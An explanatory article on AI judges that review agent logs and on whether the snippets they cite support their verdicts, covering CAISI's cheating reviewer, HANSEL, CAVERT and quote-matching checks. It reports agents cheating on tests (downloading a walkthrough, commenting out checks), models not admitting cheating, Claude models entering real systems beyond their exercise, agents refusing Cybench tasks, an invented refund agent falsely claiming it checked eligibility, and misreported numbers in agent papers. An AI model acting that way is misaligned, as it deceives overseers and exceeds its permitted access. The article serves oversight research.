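# Agent Logs as Evidence: Whether Extracted Snippets Support the Verdict

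## Agent logs, judges and the snippets behind a verdict

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by using tools, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a shop's order database. The model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. This repeats until the model ends the task or reaches a limit on time or cost. The software around the model, called the scaffold, passes messages between the model and the tools. The agent's log is the record of this whole process.

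To find out whether an agent succeeded, cheated or skipped a required check, someone has to examine its log or the files and databases it left behind. Increasingly, another language model reads the log and gives a person a short judgement, with a few quoted passages as grounds. Whether those passages are evidence for the judgement depends on how the model picked them, what surrounds them in the log and what they leave out.

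### What a log contains

A typical agent log holds the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the outputs those tools return, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Logs are also called transcripts, trajectories or traces. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts their contents into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent received before it acted, including instructions, rules, the list of tools and any system prompt. The execution is the loop in which the agent calls tools and receives their outputs. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision because graders also make mistakes.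 Inputs are the easiest part to lose. Some are held by the test's designers, some by the scaffold and some by the company that provides the model, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, including the rules a reader needs to tell whether the agent broke one.

An event is one numbered entry in a log, such as a message or a tool call together with its result. The tool result is what the environment returned to the call. The agent's account of that result can differ from it, and is usually weaker evidence. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, testers asked models about runs in which the models had tried to cheat. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

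Developers have run into the same problem. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises, apparently because they mistook those systems for part of a simulation. In their reasoning, the models had regularly called the real internet a simulation. The company then investigated further, partly by editing the evidence in the logs and re-running the models from those points. It concluded that the reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements.

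### Too many logs to read

Looking only at whether an agent passed can hide faults in the test and differences between agents, as Kirgis and colleagues show with τ-Bench Airline. In this test, an agent talks to a simulated customer, queries a database and has to follow an airline's policy document. Their analysis of logs from 13 models found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: answer keys that contradicted the policy, ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solves on all five of five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Dropping tasks that agents tend to fail will raise any average, so the finding depends on the researchers' manual check of each one. The logs also showed that a persistent customer could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though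 the two had roughly equal scores.

The volume of agent logs makes them hard to review. AISI's study of nine models on 71 hacking tasks produced 6,390 logs, many of them as long as a novel. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyses a single run in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (word fragments), 89% of them from sub-agents doing work the main agent had delegated. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million logs for further incidents like the ones above. It first screened them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, then sent 9.2 million, just under 2%, to Claude for a second look.

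Reading a sample of logs can easily miss rare behaviour. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, give lower bounds for how often agents passed CAISI's tests by cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, agents passed by disabling a check in the code in at least 0.2% of logs. At a rate of 0.2%, someone who reads 100 random logs has about an 18% chance of seeing even one case. AISI still reviews logs by hand before it publishes capability results, but manual reading no longer works as the only method.

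A judge is a model or program that reads a log and gives a verdict, which is a judgement about the run such as "succeeded" or "broke a rule". A keyword search counts as a judge, though most judges are now language models. Some can also inspect the environment in which the agent worked. A snippet is a passage or event that the judge takes from the log and cites as evidence for its verdict, and selecting snippets from the whole log is called evidence extraction. Pilditch and colleagues describe the risk of using judges as "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". A judge produces more text for someone to interpret, it can overstate its confidence, and its errors can be hard to check. Snippets are the usual response to this risk because they at least show a human where to look in the log.

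### A seven-step pipeline

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set down what has become common practice. The authors come from AISI, CAISI, the evaluation group METR and several other institutions. In their pipeline an analyst

1. defines the purpose of the analysis;
2. gathers the logs into a database;
3. explores them, partly by hand;
4. narrows the question to concrete signals that a log could contain;
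5. builds a "scanner", their word for a judge, to detect those signals;
6. validates the scanner against known correct labels;
7. uses the results, either to flag problems or for statistics.

Their worked example starts with an agent that did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which it has to find a hidden string called a flag. In some of the low-scoring logs, they saw the agent decline key steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. They tried a keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in varied language, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words.

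So they had a language model sort the logs into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (some reluctance, then real progress), indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (the agent never tries). The judge read whole logs, since an agent may refuse early and comply later. On the first small batches, it sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the log, so they had to clarify its role in the prompt. When they checked its output against their own labels, they also found agents that gave up and declared the challenge unsolvable, and they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include them.

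Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to make a judge explain its reasoning before it gives a grade, and to make it cite the relevant part of the log, because scanners "sometimes claim content is present when it's clearly not there". A sample output from their refusal scanner gives the verdict "partial" and explains that the agent refused at message 3 but continued at message 7. A reader shown only message 3 would take the run for a plain refusal. They used Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that Meridian Labs develops with AISI. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, the tool displays the explanation with links to the messages. It is less certain how much the citations help, since Dubois and colleagues say that much of what the field knows comes from informal experiments and anecdote.

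### CAISI's cheating reviewer

The system in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) has the narrower job of finding cheating in CAISI's own past tests. Three language models review each log. Each model receives the formatted log, a rubric, and some facts that the log may not make clear, such as the official score and the intended solution. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and includes an "other" category for anything new. For each category that applies, the model returns a score, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The system combines the three models' results, and CAISI's published counts include detections with an average confidence of 5 or more.

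An average confidence can hide disagreement about the evidence. Scores of 9, 4 and 2 reach the cut-off, and so do three 5s from models that each cite a different message. Human reviewers confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends including message numbers so that these reviewers know where to look. The models had been marking legitimate solutions as cheating, especially in challenges where the flag can be hidden in many places, and their reliability improved significantly once they were given the intended solution.

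In the cases that CAISI published, some snippets support the verdict much better than others. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded an online walkthrough of a Cybench challenge, searched it for text in the format of the flag, got a match and submitted it in its next turn. A snippet with a tool call, its result and the submission is nearly enough to establish cheating. In another, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, and it commented out the check so that it no longer ran. That edit alone could be a reasonable repair. A reader can recognize it as cheating only by also seeing the bug report, which had suggested removing the duplicates that caused the failure.

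Precision is the share of items returned by a search that are right, and recall is the share of all the right items that the search returns. Both measures apply to snippets as well as verdicts. For verdicts, precision is the share of runs flagged as cheating that did cheat. CAISI began with "overzealous" reviewers, accepting lower precision for higher recall, because a human can discard a false alarm but will never see a case that no reviewer flagged. Kirgis and colleagues give similar advice for rare and serious events such as a deleted database. False alarms and missed cases both matter for a claim about how often something happens, and an analyst has to measure them against human labels.

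### A refund, in seven events

The following log is invented. It is much shorter than a real one, and simple enough to hold in mind.

1. A customer asks for a refund.
2. The agent looks up the order; the tool returns a price of $80.
3. The agent thinks: "eligibility is fine".
4. The agent attempts a refund of $80; the tool returns "timeout, no refund issued".
5. The agent looks up the policy; the tool returns a 10% restocking fee and a rule to check eligibility before refunding.
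6. The agent requests a refund of $72; the tool accepts it as "pending".
7. The agent replies to the customer: "I checked your eligibility and refunded $72".

Suppose an agent never calls a required eligibility check, and a judge reads the log and returns the verdict "skipped a required check". The verdict is correct, but six questions remain about whether the judge has given good grounds for it.

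Precision and recall measure whether the judge found the right snippets. A careful reader might mark four events as relevant to the verdict: the two refund attempts (4 and 6), the rule (5) and the false assurance to the customer (7). If the judge cites events 2, 5 and 7, two of its three citations are relevant, so its precision is 67%. It has found two of the four relevant events, so its recall is 50%. Anyone can see here that the judge missed the refund attempts, but probably nobody would notice such a gap in a log of several thousand events.

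A snippet may also be invented or mislabeled. A judge might quote the words "eligibility confirmed" from the policy lookup when the lookup returned nothing like that, or it might copy event 7 correctly but present it as a tool result. An event number at least lets someone find the passage and compare it with the snippet.

A snippet can appear in the log and still not mean, in context, what the judge claims. Event 4 contains a request to refund $80, and a judge that quotes the request without its result could conclude that the customer received $80 and then another $72. The log also contains the sentence "eligibility is fine", but this is only the agent's thought, and no lookup supports it. A snippet supports a claim only if, read in context, it makes the claim more likely to be true.

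Cited snippets are sufficient if together they establish the verdict without unstated facts. Events 2, 5 and 6 establish that $72 was the right amount ($80 less 10%), but not that the customer was entitled to a refund. The verdict "skipped a required check" is harder to support with snippets because no event records a missing check. To show that the check is missing, the judge has to account for every tool call in the run and assume that the log is complete. A harsher verdict, that the agent ignored a rule it had already read, also depends on the order of events. The agent looked up the policy only after its first attempt, so only event 6 can support that verdict.

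All the evidence so far is record evidence, meaning it comes from the log. World evidence comes from inspecting the resulting files, databases or services, and it may not match the log. The refund in event 6 was only "pending", so the payment could have failed later. The timeout in event 4 might also be misleading, because payment systems sometimes complete a request after reporting that it failed. If that happened here, the customer now has $152.

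Finally, the judge may not have relied on the evidence it cites. It may have reached the verdict some other way and picked out quotations afterwards. CAISI's reviewers, for example, see the official score along with the log, and a model that sees both could base its verdict on the score and then cite whichever messages look suspicious. The judge relied on the cited evidence if changing that evidence would change the verdict. One way to test this is to edit event 5 so that the policy requires no eligibility check, then run the judge again. If the verdict is still "skipped a required check", it did not depend on the rule in event 5.

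## Finding the relevant snippets in a long log

Evidence extraction usually takes four steps: put the log in a standard form, split it into units, select the units that bear on the verdict, and return them with their positions in the log. Some systems finish all four steps before judging starts. The judge in *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that operate graphical interfaces, must list what is visible in the agent's screenshots before deciding whether the task succeeded. CAISI's reviewers pick out their messages while scoring the log. In either case, evidence can be lost at each step, and a judge that sees only the extract cannot recover it.

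### Putting the log in a standard form

Scaffolds record the same kind of work in very different ways. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of one scaffold that writes a tree of nested operations with start and end times, and another that writes a flat list of messages. It converts each log into a single sequence of steps, written (o, r, a, u). The observation o is what the agent received from its environment, usually a representation of a web page, r is its reasoning about what to do next, a is its action, such as a click or a search, and u is the address of the page on which it acted.

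In this form, an action's result can appear in the next step's observation. The request to refund $80 (event 4) in the refund log could therefore be in one step and "timeout, no refund issued" in the next, and an extractor could return the first step without the second.

Tools also leave out parts of a log when they prepare it for reading. Inspect Scout, the tool that Dubois and colleagues used, imports logs from many scaffolds and tracking services. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation, it removes system messages by default before a model reads the log. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* page describes options, off by default, that also remove the agent's reasoning or its tool calls and their output. These filters save space, but system messages often contain the agent's rules. If the shop had written its refund policy into the system prompt, a judge with the default settings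 would not see the eligibility rule unless the analyst repeated it in the question.

Compaction can also lose evidence. When a long run fills the agent's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), the scaffold summarises or trims the earlier part and the agent continues from there. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* page explains that Scout by default joins the messages from before and after each compaction, but an analyst can set it to read only those after the last one. If a compaction had fallen between events 5 and 6 of the refund log, the judge would then receive the $72 refund and the reassuring reply, but not the eligibility rule unless the summary mentioned it. Scout also skips single-turn helper agents, such as one that checks commands before the main agent runs them. Skipping them is sensible for most questions, but it is a mistake when the question is whether the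 agent ignored a warning from the checker.

Some logs are incomplete before anyone processes them. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) is a benchmark for failure attribution, the task of finding which agent and step caused a run to fail. According to the summary of that benchmark's results in *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), full logs with the agents' inputs and context improved attribution by up to 76.5% over logs of only their outputs.

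### Splitting it into units

A unit can be an event, a paragraph, a web page or a block of many messages. If the unit is too small, it separates things that make sense only together. For this reason, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool call and its result as one unit that an extractor can't split. An extractor that returned event 4 of the refund log would then always return its timeout too.

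When a log doesn't fit into the judge's context window, Scout divides it into segments that fill at most 80% of the window, asks the model the same question about each segment separately, and combines the answers. For a yes-or-no question, a single "yes" makes the whole answer "yes". For a numerical score, Scout takes the mean, so one serious incident among ten segments may barely change the result. For a choice between labels, it takes the majority label, which can miss a refusal that happened only once. Analysts can change all of these rules.

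Even the rule for yes-or-no questions can produce a wrong "no" or a wrong "yes". Suppose the question is whether the agent broke the eligibility rule, and the log is cut after event 5. The first segment has the rule but no completed refund. The second has the refund and the claim "I checked your eligibility", but not the rule. A judge could reasonably answer "no" to both and miss the breach. Now suppose the log is cut after event 4, and the agent had in fact looked up the customer's eligibility at event 3. The second segment would contain the rule and a refund but no check, so the judge would wrongly answer "yes".

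How the judge moves through the log also affects which evidence it reads. One method in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* gives the model the whole log at once. Another reveals the log step by step and stops as soon as the model picks a step as the origin of the failure, so the model never reads later evidence that might have changed its answer. A third lets an agent move around the log and retrieve what it needs, but the agent can miss anything it doesn't search for.

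### Selecting the evidence: HANSEL

Which units count as evidence depends on what the evidence is for. Zhang and colleagues built HANSEL for people who want to check the answer a web agent gave them. They first measured how much of a run these users need to see. They used 96 runs: 22 from AssistantBench, which contains time-consuming searches for information, and 74 from Online-Mind2Web, which contains navigation tasks on real websites. They excluded runs that gave no answer and tasks without a unique correct answer.

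Two researchers read each run and marked a step as evidence if someone would need it to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer. A search query, filter setting or price could qualify, but scrolling, cookie notices and blocked pages did not. The researchers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80 for steps and 0.88 for pages. The work took about 20 hours, even though the runs averaged only 12 steps. About a quarter of the steps (297 of 1,177) were evidence, and 211 of the 497 page visits contained at least one such step.

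HANSEL's extractor gives a language model, GPT-5.4, the user's request, the agent's final answer and the standardised log, with consecutive steps on the same page grouped together. The prompt asks for the smallest set of pages and steps needed to trace or verify the answer, and sets rules for choosing them:

- Prefer the latest step that fully shows a piece of information, and drop earlier steps that show less of it.
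- For a search or a form, keep the finished state and drop the typing and clicking that led to it.
- Drop failed or abandoned branches, blocked pages and repeated information.
- Quote the shortest exact text together with its step number, and return no snippet where no exact text exists.

The extractor had a page precision of 0.802 and a page recall of 0.863 against the researchers' labels. It returned 227 pages, including about 182 of the 211 that the researchers had marked as evidence and about 45 that they had not. It missed about 29 evidence pages. Two annotators checked all 532 snippets that the model returned and accepted 446 as both visible on the page and relevant to the answer, a precision of 0.838.

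Zhang and colleagues do not report snippet recall. Calculating it requires a list of every snippet the model should have returned, and the researchers marked only steps and pages. A page counts as found even if the extractor took the wrong line from it, so snippet recall could be well below 0.863.

The paper describes two types of error. Sometimes the model chose pages that were related to the task but had not contributed to the answer. Occasionally it mistook reasoning for page content and returned a snippet that was not on the page. Both are errors of precision. The paper does not discuss what was on the 29 missing pages, which would interest an auditor more.

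Recall can also miss the loss of relevant evidence, because the researchers labelled the runs by much the same rules that the extractor follows. They did not count steps from a plan the agent later abandoned, or information it saw but did not use, as evidence. For example, an agent looking for the cheapest apartment might come across one, abandon that search and report a more expensive one. The page with the cheaper apartment shows that the answer is wrong, but an extractor could drop it without losing recall.

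These rules are reasonable for tracing an answer but risky for a verdict on the agent's conduct. Event 4 of the refund log is a failed attempt that event 6 replaces, so HANSEL's rules would probably drop it. But event 4 is the only sign that the agent tried to pay before reading the policy, and that the customer may have received money twice.

*Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its system, CAVERT, checks whether agents that share a memory have met their duties, such as cancelling an order after someone revokes its approval. The extraction prompt includes the instruction "Do not discard weak, failed, tentative, partial, or contradictory states". The model has to record the status of each item, so a failed attempt stays in the extract and is marked as failed. This presumably makes extracts longer, but it suits questions about conduct better.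 HANSEL's model copies out the text of each snippet along with its step number, whereas CAVERT's model can return just an event number, and ordinary code then copies the text from the log.

### People checking answers with HANSEL

HANSEL shows each extracted page as a live web page, with the agent's searches and filters restored and the snippets highlighted in red. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary chat interface that gave the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. Both interfaces included the step-by-step log. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with each interface, and had five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could correct them. In one case, the agent had looked for apartments in Highland Park when the user asked for Detroit.

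HANSEL saved time and effort. In trials that ended in a correct answer, participants took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the chat interface. On a seven-point scale, they rated their effort at 2.89 with HANSEL and 4.39 with the chat interface. Both differences were statistically significant.

Participants were correct in 46 of 56 trials (82.1%) with HANSEL and 42 of 56 (75.0%) without it, a difference that was not significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants found the right one in 67.9% of trials with HANSEL and 60.7% without, a difference of two trials. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of seven. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, then accepted its answer without checking whether those steps were correct. Zhang and colleagues see a risk of over-trust in this, and the results give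 some support to that concern.

The study can't show how much of the saving comes from extraction, because participants also got the live pages and the highlighting. It also didn't compare complete extracts with incomplete ones, so it doesn't tell us how well people do when the extractor drops the only page that shows the mistake.

### Grouping events instead of discarding them

Sun and colleagues try to make evidence easier to find by rearranging the log. They first built AgentMonBench, which tests whether a judge can identify which of a coding agent's decisions the user should check, and can cite the evidence for them. It has three test sets of 100 examples each.

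SpecGAP pairs software projects with documents that describe them and deletes a few conditions from each document, 484 in all. The judge has to find the behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies. SilentSwap leaves the document intact but makes five changes to the code that contradict it and that the project's existing tests don't catch. FeedbackTrace uses logs of real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The judge sees the session up to the objection and has to name the decision at issue and cite one or two units as evidence.

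FeedbackTrace is the closest of the three to the problem of finding snippets in a long log. Its sessions average about 54,000 tokens, and the longest has over 326,000. Choosing the right evidence was hard even with hindsight. A language model drafted the reference evidence after seeing the user's objection, and human reviewers kept its selection in only 64 of the 100 sessions.

The researchers' method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, involves no language model until the judge starts to read. For a log, a program builds the graph as follows:

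1. It divides the log into units: single paragraphs of the agent's replies, and tool calls with their results. Each keeps its original text and identifier.
2. It groups the units into "behaviours". A behaviour joins a request by the user to the actions the agent took and the response it gave. The program matches them through explicit links in the log, such as the identifiers of tool calls.
3. It groups behaviours into tasks, and links a task to the one that follows it and to any earlier task that it cites.

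The judge then reads the log task by task, with the most recent task marked as current. In the refund log, the customer's request, all the tool calls and the reply "I checked your eligibility" would appear together, and it would be fairly easy to see that none of the calls is an eligibility check. Because the program follows fixed rules, the same log always yields the same graph, and no model can introduce a false summary. But the method needs a log with usable links, and it leaves out the system context at the start of the log and user messages that don't belong to any behaviour.

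Sun and colleagues ran eight models on FeedbackTrace, once with the raw log and once with the graph. The evidence hit rate is the share of sessions in which a model cited at least one of the reference units.

| Model | Raw log | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 60% |
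| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 55% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 57% |

A gain of three or four sessions in 100 could be luck for any one model, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these rates. All eight models improved, which is better evidence of a real gain. The measure requires only one matching unit, even where the reference has two, but gives no credit for a different unit that proves the same point. The best models still cited none of the reference evidence in 39 of 100 sessions.

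The graph doesn't improve every result. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra found reference evidence more often but scored slightly lower on naming the right decision (0.508, down from 0.513) and on how well its evidence supported the reference decision (0.565, down from 0.588). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got slightly worse at identifying the missing conditions in SpecGAP. A separate test of false alarms included 50 sessions with nothing to report. GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 88% of those sessions without the graph and still did so in 84% with it, while GLM-5.3's rate fell from 36% to 16%.

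Hit rates also fell as sessions got longer. Across three of the models, the average hit rate on raw logs was 67% in the shortest third of sessions and 42% in the longest. In the longest third, the graph improved all three models' hit rates, by an average of 11 percentage points. Results were mixed in shorter sessions, where GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with the graph in the middle third and Kimi K3 did worse with it in the shortest.

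*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different kind of graph. When the failure began at step 5 or later, Claude Sonnet 4 located the exact step in 10.8% of cases from the raw log and in 40.5% with the graph. Opus 5, which was already better at reading raw logs, gained less.

Partly rearranging a log may be worse than leaving it as it is. When Sun and colleagues kept the tasks but split the behaviours into separate units, the hit rate fell to 49% for Kimi K3 and 45% for GLM-5.3, below both models' rates with the raw log. This is probably because the models lost the original order of events and the link between what the user asked for and what the agent did.

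The researchers also traced the causes of failures in three of the models. In FeedbackTrace, every time a model failed to name the decision correctly, its input contained the complete reference evidence, but the model misjudged the relevant events or chose others. In the two code-based test sets, the judge has to decide which files to open, and between 19% and 31% of the analysed failures occurred because the necessary evidence never reached the model.

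### Why omissions are hard to notice

Suppose an analyst runs an extractor on the refund log with the filter that removes tool calls and their output. This leaves the customer's request, the agent's thought "eligibility is fine", and its reply "I checked your eligibility and refunded $72". The extractor returns the reply, event 7. The quotation is exact and the event is relevant to whether the agent skipped a required check, so precision is 100%. But it is only one of four relevant events, so recall is 25%. The extractor misses event 5, which contains the rule. Without that event, a reviewer has no reason to think a check was required, and the agent appears careful.

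A reviewer can catch a wrong snippet by checking it against the log, but can find a missing one only by reading the log itself, which is the work the extract was supposed to save. Similarly, annotators can estimate precision from the returned snippets alone, as HANSEL's did, but to estimate recall they also have to read the rest of the log.

Users can sometimes see that evidence is missing. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent that had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum and answered from "domain knowledge" rather than any web page. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for this answer, and a user would probably wonder why. Missing evidence is harder to notice when an extract includes two of three relevant pages, because the extract looks complete.

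A better judge can't make up for missing evidence, as an experiment by Yu and colleagues shows. They constructed pairs of runs under the same rule and had people label them, which gave 398 pairs in which one run complied and the other did not. They then removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether a repair had lasted until the deadline. This left the two runs identical in 328 pairs (82.4%), up from four before the removal. In one pair, both agents make the same security repair, but a later rollback undoes one of the repairs. A judge that doesn't see the rollback has to treat the two runs alike, however well it reasons. Because the researchers chose what to remove, 82.4% is a poor estimate of how often ordinary extractors make such runs indistinguishable.

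CAVERT goes through the log section by section and keeps a list of the events it has covered. It accepts the claim that an agent never did something only if it has completed a review of every section and found the action in none of them. If a review is missing, the question stays open. This protects against unread sections, but not against a model overlooking the action in a section it reads, or a log that never recorded it. In a further test, Yu and colleagues deleted delivery confirmations and similar records from logs. In 76 of the resulting logs, the remaining evidence was not enough to determine whether the agents had complied, but CAVERT still returned "no violation" for 25 of them.

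## Checking that a quoted snippet is real and correctly attributed

A judge that picks the right events can still misquote them. A language model generates a quotation one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing forces it to copy the log exactly. It may tidy the wording, merge two passages, or write what a log of that kind usually contains.

How often a quotation is real and correctly attributed depends heavily on the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to back each claim with a quotation from medical guidelines. Allowing for formatting differences and ellipses, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations appeared in the section they cited, compared with 98.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's and only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Small, cheap models are the obvious choice for screening thousands of logs, and a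 long log is probably harder to quote accurately than a guideline.

A real quotation can still be attributed to the wrong event, speaker or quantity. Agents repeat themselves and restate what their tools return, so the same words may occur in several events. *EG-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents, tested whether a judge could name the first citation that gave enough evidence for each of 67 claims from ten search runs. The judge agreed with human annotators on 94.0% of the claims, which leaves about four errors. A judge can also credit words to the wrong speaker, as HANSEL's extractor did when it presented reasoning as page content, or attach a number to the wrong quantity. For example, the figure $72 is in events 6 and 7 of the refund log, but a judge that cites it as the price of the order is wrong, because the price was $80.

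### A mechanical check

Ordinary code can catch many of these errors without another model:

1. Require the judge to give an event number, a verbatim quotation and the source of the words (customer, agent or tool) for each finding.
2. Look up the event. If it doesn't exist, the check fails.
3. In both the quotation and the event, reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to one space and ignore capital letters.
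4. Search for the quotation as an exact string in that event.
5. Compare the source that the judge named with the one in the log.
6. If any of these steps fails, withdraw the finding.

In the refund log, a judge that quotes "eligibility confirmed" from event 5 fails at step 4. A judge that quotes "I checked your eligibility" from event 7 but presents it as a tool result fails at step 5. Step 5 needs care when an event combines a tool call with its result, as in event 4, where the agent requests an $80 refund and the tool returns "timeout, no refund issued."

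Withdrawing a finding because its quote can't be found should leave the question open. The judge may have misquoted a real passage, so a failed search is poor evidence for the opposite verdict.

A check with no minimum length passes very short quotations too easily. The word "refund" is in five of the seven events, and an empty string is a substring of any text, so a finding that quotes nothing can pass. But a five-word minimum, for example, would reject quotations of short tool results such as "pending". One solution is to accept a shorter quotation only if it is the entire tool result.

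Searching one event is more reliable than searching the whole log because the same string can appear many times. An agent may run the same test 50 times and get "1 failed" on 49 of those runs. A search of the whole log would find the phrase but wouldn't show whether the last run failed.

Allowing ellipses is riskier. A program can split the quotation at each ellipsis and check that the pieces appear in order, but a judge could then shorten the result in event 4 to "timeout … refund issued", which would pass the check despite omitting the word "no". It is safer to require one unbroken passage and let the judge cite a second one if necessary.

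Ignoring capitalization is harmless in prose, but it can hide a difference in a password or in the flag of a hacking challenge. The program should also search the text as the judge read it. Log files often store a line break as `\n`, so an accurate quotation that spans two lines would not match the raw file.

Exact matching rejects even accurate paraphrases. An analyst can let the judge paraphrase in its explanation if the judge also supplies an exact quotation for the program to find.

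When the evidence is a screenshot, there may be no text to search. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate desktop software, used a judge that chose relevant steps from the log and scored the task from the screenshots of those steps. The judge matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, while a program that inspected the state of the applications matched them on 113. Sometimes the judge could see only a small part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest. Text recognition could make the visible part searchable, but it would add errors and couldn't recover text that wasn't visible.

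### Four working versions

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict form of the check. In this benchmark, one agent builds a customer-support agent from a company's documents. A judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, then inspects the support agent's files to see which company rules they contain. For each rule it marks as present, the judge must copy one unbroken passage of at most 300 characters from the files. A program normalises spaces and case and changes the verdict to "absent" if the passage is not an exact substring of the files. A similar check covers the conversation turns that the judge marks as the support agent's requests for information.

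Requiring a quotation protects against invented evidence only for "present" verdicts, because an "absent" verdict needs none. When a support agent mishandles a ticket, the benchmark attributes the failure to the builder if a necessary rule is missing and to the support agent if the rule was there. Because a "present" verdict is changed to "absent" when its quotation fails the check, a careless quotation of a rule that the files do contain can shift the blame to the builder. Devanathan and colleagues found that most failures happened even though the support agent had the rule, so this error can't explain their result. The check doesn't affect the tickets' pass rates, which come from programs that inspect the final state of the ticketing system.

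In CAVERT, Yu and colleagues avoid most copying errors by having the model choose the identifier of an event, or of a marked span within it, and having a program copy the text. The program also fills in the name of whoever produced the text, and checks that the events exist, that any quotations match them, and that the events are in a possible order. If a required quotation is missing from the source, the matter becomes "unknown". In a constructed example, an agent approves a supplier without the required verification. The verdict changes from "violation" to "undetermined" when the quotation supporting it is not in the log.

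If a model cites an event only by its identifier and writes 6 instead of 5, the program will copy event 6 exactly and nothing will look wrong. If the model must also supply a quotation, the error can usually be caught because the quotation won't match event 6.

Inspect Scout numbers the messages in a log and labels each with its speaker, for example "[M1] USER". According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* page, the numbering continues when the tool divides a long log into segments, so M40 refers to the same message throughout. The links in the judge's explanation rely on these numbers, but the page doesn't describe any check that quoted words match the message. A judge could attribute invented words to M40 and the link would still work, so the reader has to open it and compare the quote with the message.

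Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, turn the check into a score. Their Evidence Grounding Score is the share of a judge's quoted text that a program can find in the source document:

Evidence Grounding Score = total length of the quotations found ÷ total length of all quotations

A quotation counts as found if at least 80% of its tokens match. This allows small errors, but also some serious ones. If a policy reads "check eligibility before issuing refunds" and a judge quotes it as "check eligibility after issuing refunds", four of the five words match, which is exactly 80%, so the quotation counts as found even though it reverses the order of the steps.

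In their worked example, a judge checks three statements about a job applicant against a résumé. It finds support for two and correctly rejects the third, that the applicant led a team of 12. The score is 2/3, or 0.67, counting each quotation equally regardless of length. A correct verdict can therefore receive a low score, because a judge may quote a false statement to reject it.

Qi and colleagues report no accuracy for this score alone. They combine it with two other measures of the judge's reasoning and test how often the combination ranks a correct verdict above a wrong one. It did so 57% to 72% of the time on four datasets, compared with 50% by chance. Simple counts of words, hedges, negations and quotations did better on three of the four. Combining the three measures with these four counts was more useful. In three tasks that required checking facts, flagging 18% to 23% of the verdicts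 for human review caught 71% to 88% of the errors. The grounding score is best treated as a warning sign that helps a reviewer decide which verdicts to read first.

### Real numbers, wrong results

String matching is weakest when the quoted text is a number. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) studied papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI research agents each worked on 15 open scientific problems. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Most of the failures came from mismatches between the paper and the work. Submissions failed 52% of the checks on whether the paper agreed with the code and 38% of the checks on whether its numbers were traceable, but only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values.

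The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable to the result the paper described, 47 appeared in the agent's files but only as values for something else, and 6 did not appear in the files at all. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%, or 81% after adjusting for how the researchers drew the sample) were real values that had been misattributed. The other six may not have been invented either, since an agent can compute a value without saving it.

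Some of the misattributed numbers would fool a quick reader:

- One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method. The matching value in the files was a standard deviation from a different run.
- A score of 0.9992 for a proposed method belonged to the baseline it was supposed to beat.
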